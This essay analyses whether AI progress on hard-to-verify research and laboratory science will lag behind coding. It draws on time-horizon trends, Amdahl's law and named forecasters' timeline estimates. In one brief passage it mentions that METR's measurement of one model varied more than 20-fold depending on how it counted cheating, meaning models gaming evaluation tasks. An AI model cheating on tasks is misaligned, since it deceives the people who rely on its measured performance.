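A researcher at MATS, an AI safety research programme, replies that taste might be improving without anyone noticing. If models' ideas are all still too poor to use, people will conclude that nothing has changed, even if each generation's ideas are closer to being usable. To demonstrate the effect, the researcher gave the same task to 12 models released over three years, with three attempts each.

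The task was to code an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper. A small network, the judge, has to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two programs take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. They choose by searching possible continuations of the game, much as a chess program does. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

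GPT-3's code quickly became nonsense, and GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the debate correctly. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a genuine search and debate, in one of its three attempts. The code from o3 looked mostly right but contained subtle errors. One such error among models of that period was a missing minus sign, which made the lying program cooperate with its opponent. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but a count of only complete successes would have stayed near zero until GPT-5.

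A simple calculation explains the apparent jump. Suppose a model has the same chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

The step from 50% to 80% is the largest improvement in the table, but it hardly affects the chance of a complete success.

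The researcher also points out that this task would have looked unsuitable for RL in 2023, because attempts were so poor that a grader could hardly have told better ones from worse ones. Once models began to write partly correct programs, the same 14 requirements were enough to tell them apart. In this case, the obstacle had been the poor quality of the attempts rather than the difficulty of checking them.

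This is a good warning against judging progress only by whether the final product is usable. But it is weak evidence about taste, because the experiment already existed and the researcher knew what a correct version had to contain. Nobody has a comparable list of what makes a research idea good. Models also have the opposite problem with ideas. In the Stanford studies, Claude's ideas looked better than people's until someone tried them, so the difficulty was in telling which plausible ideas were good.

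But the argument's second premise is too broad. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* expects AI to automate tasks that merely take a lot of resources to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. Evaluating many machine learning ideas is a task of this kind, and Zou and colleagues' model learned one useful form of taste from the results of past code changes. The argument is much stronger for ideas whose value takes years to become clear.

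It may also overemphasise checking. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* uses records of AI attempts at METR's tasks to test several explanations for why models are much better at some things than others. It finds little or no support for any of them, though its author attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and method.

Researchers could check whether taste is improving by repeating the unpublished-papers test on successive models and having experts grade individual decisions, such as the choice of data, the first experiment and when to abandon an approach. Steady gains would support the MATS researcher's suggestion, even if every finished paper was still unpublishable. If the grades stayed flat while coding scores rose, the shortage of feedback would be a better explanation.

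### Whether the trend already includes the difficulty

In his 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argued against people who expected better environments to cause a sudden acceleration:

1. AI companies were already acquiring better environments in late 2024 and 2025, and these produced a substantial part of the progress in that period.
2. A steady trend is the combined result of many such advances, each of which looks enormous to the people working on it. Without them, progress would have slowed.
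3. So better environments are a reason to expect the trend to continue, not to speed up.

The same reasoning is also an argument against a delay. Companies struggled to build environments throughout that period, and models improved anyway. A forecaster who starts from the trend and then adds time because environments are hard to build may be counting the difficulty twice.

Outside evidence supports the first premise. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and they attribute major recent gains to more RL. Greenblatt also notes that companies that spend more on environments have to take resources from other work. If that work was nearly as useful, the shift will make little difference to the overall rate of progress.

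Commenters on the Redwood Research post accept much of this but doubt that the trend is reliable enough. One objects that METR's measurements are noisy, cover only about two years and don't measure what people care about most. Another doubts that the trend accounts for everything when companies are short of people and can't test all their ideas. Greenblatt himself says progress could slow or depart from the trend, and he counts perhaps two massive breaks in about 20 years.

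A more serious problem with using Greenblatt's argument as evidence against a delay is that METR measures mainly coding tasks with automatic scores. The trend therefore includes the difficulty of building environments for coding, but not for chemistry, where a rollout can cost hundreds of times as much. The argument is persuasive for forecasts about coding and the parts of AI research that resemble it, but it gives much less reason to expect the same pace in open-ended research.

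Greenblatt and those who expect a delay therefore disagree about whether the difficulty of the remaining tasks is growing faster than companies' efforts. Repeatedly measuring AI performance on research tasks graded by experts would help settle this. If progress on those tasks slowed while progress on coding stayed on trend, that would mean the coding trend had left out an important difficulty.

### Experiments that need only a computer

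Some people who expect rapid progress say that AI companies need to automate only AI research. Once they have a superhuman AI researcher, millions of copies could work out how to make models learn efficiently from experience, and then automate everything else. The experiments needed to get started would all run on computers.

But experiments that run on a computer can still be expensive or hard to judge. In his 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that most machine-learning research at AI companies requires either expensive tests or good judgement about ideas, experiments and results. Work that is easy and cheap to check includes writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment, building straightforward internal tools and testing prompts on a good benchmark. He expects AI that excelled only at such work to speed up the companies' research moderately before something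 else limited their progress.

Small experiments can also miss important improvements. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the innovations it tested gave small gains that didn't depend on the scale of training. Together they came to less than a tenfold improvement, which was under 10% of the total the researchers estimated. Most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency came from innovations that help more as computing increases. An agent that could run only small experiments might discard those innovations as useless. It could check whether a benefit grows across several small scales but would have to extrapolate far beyond them. A co-author adds in the discussion of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the analysis measures only how well models predict text and leaves out improvements such as training them to follow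 instructions.

Research on training data may be easier to automate. The experiment with old and new data used only small models but found large gains. Commenting on it, Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results.

The disagreement is about how much progress small experiments can produce. A company could give agents and human researchers the same budget for small experiments, ask each group to recommend changes, and test the recommendations in one large training run. If the agents' changes worked as well as the humans', AI research could speed up a great deal even without environments for discovery in other sciences.

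### Environments that AI builds

If AI can build good environments, it could end the shortage that is supposed to cause the delay. Agents can already generate coding tasks for a few cents each, and better models might build better environments for their successors.

Greenblatt accepted in 2025 that such a loop could speed up progress, but he expected it to start gradually because AI can help people build mediocre environments long before it can build excellent ones alone. In 2026 he was still unsure whether the work of building environments is easy to check, or how much harm it does if many of them are faulty.

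AI makes a company's whole budget for tasks go further, but the company still has to choose whether to spend the savings on more tasks or on better ones. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that on a fixed budget, making more tasks means that each one tends to be less informative and to cover a narrower range of work.

Optimists and pessimists disagree most about whether a model can write a reliable grader for work it can't yet do. In coding it often can, because it can start from a working program or a solved task, just as the designer of a simulated world starts with the answer. But Reed argues that automated researchers won't be able to judge success at tasks they don't yet understand. He seems to be right about open scientific questions, unless an experiment can test the answer.

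A fair test would train two copies of a model at the same total cost, one in AI-built environments and the other in expert-built ones. Specialists could then compare the copies' work on unpublished research questions without knowing which was which. If the copy trained in AI-built environments did as well as the other, the cost of expert labour would no longer be a good reason to expect a delay.

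### Many attempts with modest taste

AI might also speed up research without acquiring excellent taste. Greenblatt says in his 2026 post for Redwood Research that much AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that doesn't depend on brilliant ideas. Very fast engineers with mediocre taste could therefore make a large difference, and he thinks models might resemble them after moderate improvements. People would still provide ideas and some judgement, while AI did large parts of each project alone.

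How well quantity makes up for poor taste depends on the price of an experiment. Suppose an expert's idea costs $1,000 in working time and succeeds one time in five, while a model's idea costs $10 and succeeds one time in 25. The average cost of one success, assuming that the experiment always identifies it correctly, is then:

| Cost of one experiment | Expert's ideas | Model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
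| $10 | $5,050 | $500 |
| $240 | $6,200 | $6,250 |
| $10,000 | $55,000 | $250,250 |

The model's ideas cost a tenth as much per success as the expert's when each experiment costs $10, about the price of the experiments Si and colleagues used to reward an ideator, but more than four times as much when each costs $10,000. These success rates are only illustrative, and the gap between them can be much smaller, as it was between GPT-5.5 and the human experts in Zou and colleagues' test.

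Greenblatt similarly says that models would need research taste at least as good as that of top human experts to use expensive resources better than those experts do. Companies generally can't train models on experiments as expensive as those the models will run once deployed, so the models would have to learn from cheaper experiments and apply what they learned to more expensive ones. Greenblatt thinks this might not be very hard.

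A model also has to keep trying until it succeeds and recognise when it has, whereas the agents behind the two rejected papers gave up early. Researchers could measure how far running more experiments makes up for poor taste by giving agents and experts the same total budget on the same problems and varying how much of it each experiment uses. Poor taste would hold back research mainly when each experiment uses so much of the budget that the experts get better results.

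## How large a delay would a forecast have to allow for?

If hard-to-check research does lag behind coding, a forecaster has to decide how many months or years to add to the timeline. Two simple models illustrate the rough size of the delay, but their results depend on numbers that nobody has measured well.

### A lag in time horizon

The first model starts from the 50% time horizon that METR measures. Suppose this horizon doubles every *D* months for all tasks, but is *k* times shorter for hard-to-verify tasks than for easy-to-verify ones. Hard-to-verify tasks then reach any given length later by

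$$\text{delay}=D\log_2 k$$

A 16-fold lag amounts to four doublings, so it costs 16 months if each doubling takes four months.

| Lag (*k*) | Delay if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 16 | 16 months | 28 months |
| 100 | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 | 40 months | 70 months |

Because of the logarithm, even a huge lag costs only a few years as long as the trend continues.

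METR's doubling time for 2019–2025 was roughly seven months. Its January 2026 table gave 89 days for the period since 2024, though METR later lowered the values of some recent models by up to 20%. Other recent estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute and one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, are close to four months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for one recent model varied more than 20-fold depending on how it counted cheating. So it isn't clear which column applies now.

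The right *k* depends on which tasks the forecaster starts from. By Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research, and assuming a four-month doubling time, a forecaster who extends METR's trend to ordinary tasks at AI companies should add four to six months to allow for a two- to threefold lag. A forecaster who starts from the software tasks that are easiest to verify should add 21–24 months to allow for a 40- to 60-fold lag. Nobody has measured *k* for open-ended research.

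It is also unclear how long a time horizon AI needs to automate research. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends METR's trend to tasks that take a person a month, and finds that requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by a few months on the recent trend and by about a year on the long-run one. But its author says in the comments that even a one-year horizon at 50% success would very likely not be enough to automate AI research. Raising the requirement from a month to a year adds 14 months at a four-month doubling time, nearly as much as a 16-fold lag would.

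### When the two kinds of task improve at different rates

The delay grows if hard-to-verify tasks also improve more slowly. Let *D*ₑ be the doubling time for easy-to-verify tasks and *D*ₕ the doubling time for hard-to-verify ones. If easy-to-verify tasks are still *n* doublings short of the length required, then

$$\text{delay}=D_h\log_2 k+(D_h-D_e)\,n$$

The table uses a 16-fold lag today and a four-month doubling time for easy-to-verify tasks.

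| Doubling time for hard-to-verify tasks | Delay if *n* = 0 | Delay if *n* = 3 | Delay if *n* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| 8 months | 32 months | 44 months | 56 months |
| 12 months | 48 months | 72 months | 96 months |

A difference in speed can therefore matter much more than the size of today's gap. The last two rows show what would happen if judgement improved only through pre-training, which Greenblatt thinks advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. The first row shows what could happen if companies learned to build good discovery environments and research began to catch up.

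Greenblatt thinks taste is improving slowly, but he says the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary company work doesn't seem to be growing quickly. He thinks progress on easy-to-verify software tasks has become faster than exponential, because a model that can notice and fix its own mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely.

This last point shows a weakness of measuring the delay as a gap. If progress on easy-to-verify tasks suddenly sped up while progress on research continued as before, the gap would widen, but AI would not automate research any later. A forecaster who moved the date for coding earlier would be wrong to move the date for research earlier by the same amount, or to move it later.

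### When part of the work stays slow

The second model divides research into work that AI speeds up and work that it doesn't. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the total speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research as a whole can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does 70% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes 2.7 times faster. Even if AI did that 70% instantly, research would go only 3.3 times faster.

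| Share of work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if *s* = 10 | Total speed-up if *s* = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

More training on coding would mostly make AI faster at the 70% of the work it already helps with. Making it ten times faster again there would raise the overall speedup from 2.7 to 3.3. Discovery environments, if they worked, would extend AI's help to more of the work, and reaching 90% would raise the speedup from 2.7 to 5.3.

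Suppose a milestone would take people six years of research without AI. A forecaster who assumes that AI speeds up all of the work tenfold would expect it in about seven months. If 30% of the work stays at human speed and the rest speeds up tenfold, the milestone would take about 27 months, so the forecast would be 19 or 20 months too early.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a similar effect within AI development in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half the resources, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process came to need no resources at all, overall efficiency would only double. Progress speeds up for a while, then stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process. They call this a "growth spurt". A spurt can also end because a process reaches its natural limit, since code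 that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve at most twofold. They expect AI to help more where checking results takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, than where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. It notes that several prominent researchers, including Andrej Karpathy and Terence Tao, think such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, *s* is large for the easy improvements and close to 1 for the rest.

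Amdahl's law can also make the delay look too long, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. As described in the previous section, a company with very cheap programming might test many more ideas instead of waiting for better ones.

The fractions are probably much less favourable in a laboratory. If thinking, analysis and writing take up 30% of a materials project and the rest is physical work, AI that did the first three instantly would make the project only 1.4 times faster. Better taste in choosing experiments could help more by making some of them unnecessary. If it also halved the physical work, the project would go 2.9 times faster without any faster equipment.

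### What forecasters have allowed for

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of AI timelines. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland made a similar change.

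In a later update, the AI Futures Project adds a forecast based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 now, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months}$$

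which, counted from the summer of 2026, leads to the spring of 2028. The forecasters got similar dates by extending the trends in time horizon and in AI companies' revenue. They take some encouragement from this agreement, but the same people chose the numbers for all three methods, and they admit that they may have leaned towards confirming their existing views.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. The wait is 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4, and this 31-month difference is larger than the delay from a 16-fold lag at either doubling time. A forecaster would therefore do well to find out how much AI helps programmers now before worrying about *k*.

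The uplift calculation leaves out research taste, which the group's model treats as a later stage. After seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, the group raised its estimates of how quickly taste will improve. Lifland moved the relevant setting from 2.1 to 2.3, and Brendan Halstead chose 2.69, while Kokotajlo was already at 3. According to Halstead, preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" in research taste. But P-Zero tested taste on verifiable tasks, so the results don't show that a model can choose well among ideas that are hard to check, which is where the delay would come from.

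Lifland comes closest to allowing for a shortage of environments. He points out that the model assumes data will improve in proportion to algorithms, and guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least if AI-generated data proves hard to rely on fully. He also adds time for mistakes nobody has spotted. An earlier version of the model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but he set his own median at 2030 and now thinks his estimate was more accurate. Halstead thinks the current model is too confident and lowers its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

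All these dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Government restrictions, or pauses like OpenAI's in 2026, would add to any delay from hard-to-verify work.

In his April 2026 post, Greenblatt puts the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15% before. In a footnote, he gives 30% to "parity", the point at which a company would lose less by firing every human in AI research than by going back to the AI of 2020. He gives perhaps 26% to full automation, where firing all those people would slow the work by only about 5%. His median for parity is early 2031.

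He made this change even though he thinks AI is at least several years from matching the research taste of the best human experts. His forecast therefore already allows for hard-to-verify work, while a forecast that only extended the trend in coding might need a correction for it.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI repeated its aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a company target with no probability attached. It is slightly earlier than Kokotajlo's Q1 median for a milestone that concerns only coding.

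The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), but for a much more demanding milestone. The panel forecast when AGI would arrive, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI that automated nearly all AI research would not meet this definition if it were only a mediocre lawyer. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, if it does arrive by then, expected it in 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

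| Forecast or target | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, Q1 2026 | AI preferred to all human software engineers | Median of mid-2028 |
| Halstead | The same | 60% by January 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Median of early 2031 |
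| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

The gap between the first and last rows says little about how hard research is to verify, because the forecasts concern such different achievements.

### What the companies' own figures show

The most direct measurements come from AI companies reporting on themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so errors in the models' judgement could affect both the research and the measurement.

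By Amdahl's law, if Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times faster. But Claude also helps with much of the rest, and the work it leads takes time, so the index can't be converted into a speed-up. The index's rapid rise is more informative, because it suggests that *f* is growing quickly, at least at one company.

Some of the other figures measure effort or output more than progress:

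- Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding tool, and code output per person has risen eightfold, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.
- The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February 2026 and roughly $600 by late August, as Willison (2026) reads from OpenAI's chart.
- The share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to running models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, according to an OpenAI statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

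The agents are presumably at least somewhat useful, since researchers use them this much. But researchers can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and spending can rise because a new model costs more to run.

OpenAI has also published data on real research tasks. In September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. The futurist Ramez Naam sees no upward trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. According to the summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process and that its overall progress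 shows no sign of accelerating.

METR reached a different conclusion in a more recent report on Anthropic. According to passages quoted by Noahpinion, METR found that Anthropic's progress accelerated in late 2025 for reasons other than faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR is an outside organisation, but it relied on unpublished data from Anthropic and the company's internal index of capability. That may explain part of the disagreement with Naam, and it makes METR's conclusion hard for others to check.

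If progress has sped up, every delay in the first model gets shorter. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged it could now be advancing twice as fast as in 2024–2025. This is a second-hand claim in an opinion piece, but if a doubling took two months instead of four, a 16-fold lag would mean a delay of eight months instead of 16.

### Whether AI research can keep accelerating itself

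Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for such an acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research. Both research effort and algorithmic efficiency have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general measure of how capable models are.
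3. The number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. This is roughly 6.5.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so the second quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate it, the economists note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers now report working four times as fast. That gives

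$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 9\%$$

per point, which is below the threshold. For the average to reach the threshold, engineers would have had to become about 12 times as fast.

The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. Putting Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 into the same formula gives about 3%, which means the feedback would need to be 4.6 times stronger. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates roughly 5–10 times.

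However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If it started at zero and rose steadily with each point, it would now be twice the average, or about 17%, which is above the threshold. With an uplift of 2 instead of 4, it would now be about 9%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the average can't rule out much. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't exclude a long and rapid acceleration.

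The difficulty of verification could stop the feedback from getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of taste and a shortage of data among the possible bottlenecks. They say people are only beginning to learn how to build better RL environments, but that AI could help design them. Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, is more optimistic. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI has recently become good at, where great persistence uncovers many fairly easy results. The comparison is most convincing for research with cheap experiments, because a failed proof wastes little more than computing time, while an idea that works only in a very large training run can be tested only a few times.

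### The further delay for laboratory science

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might be slow to benefit laboratory science. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The acceleration needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry but slowly in messier fields. The lag *k* for laboratory science would then grow during the acceleration. It could also shrink suddenly if an AI system that was good only at narrow research discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

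The optimists expect automated researchers to find such a method within months, and think AI can transform the world less than a year after it automates its own improvement, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Without that method, each laboratory science would need its own data and environments, and the second model's limit on physical work would still apply.

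Greenblatt's median forecast for parity in AI research is early 2031, and his median for parity in everything needed to maintain the AI industry and win wars is late 2034. The later milestone includes research in materials, energy and biotechnology. For roughly comparable milestones, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gives early 2030 and mid-2032. The gaps are nearly four years and about two and a half years, but Greenblatt warns that the difference between two medians overstates the typical wait, because each date has a small chance of being very late. For another pair of milestones, his medians are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a typical wait of about 1.75 years if the first arrives before 2035. The late-2034 milestone also requires factories and mines that run without people, so AI might automate much of laboratory research before then.
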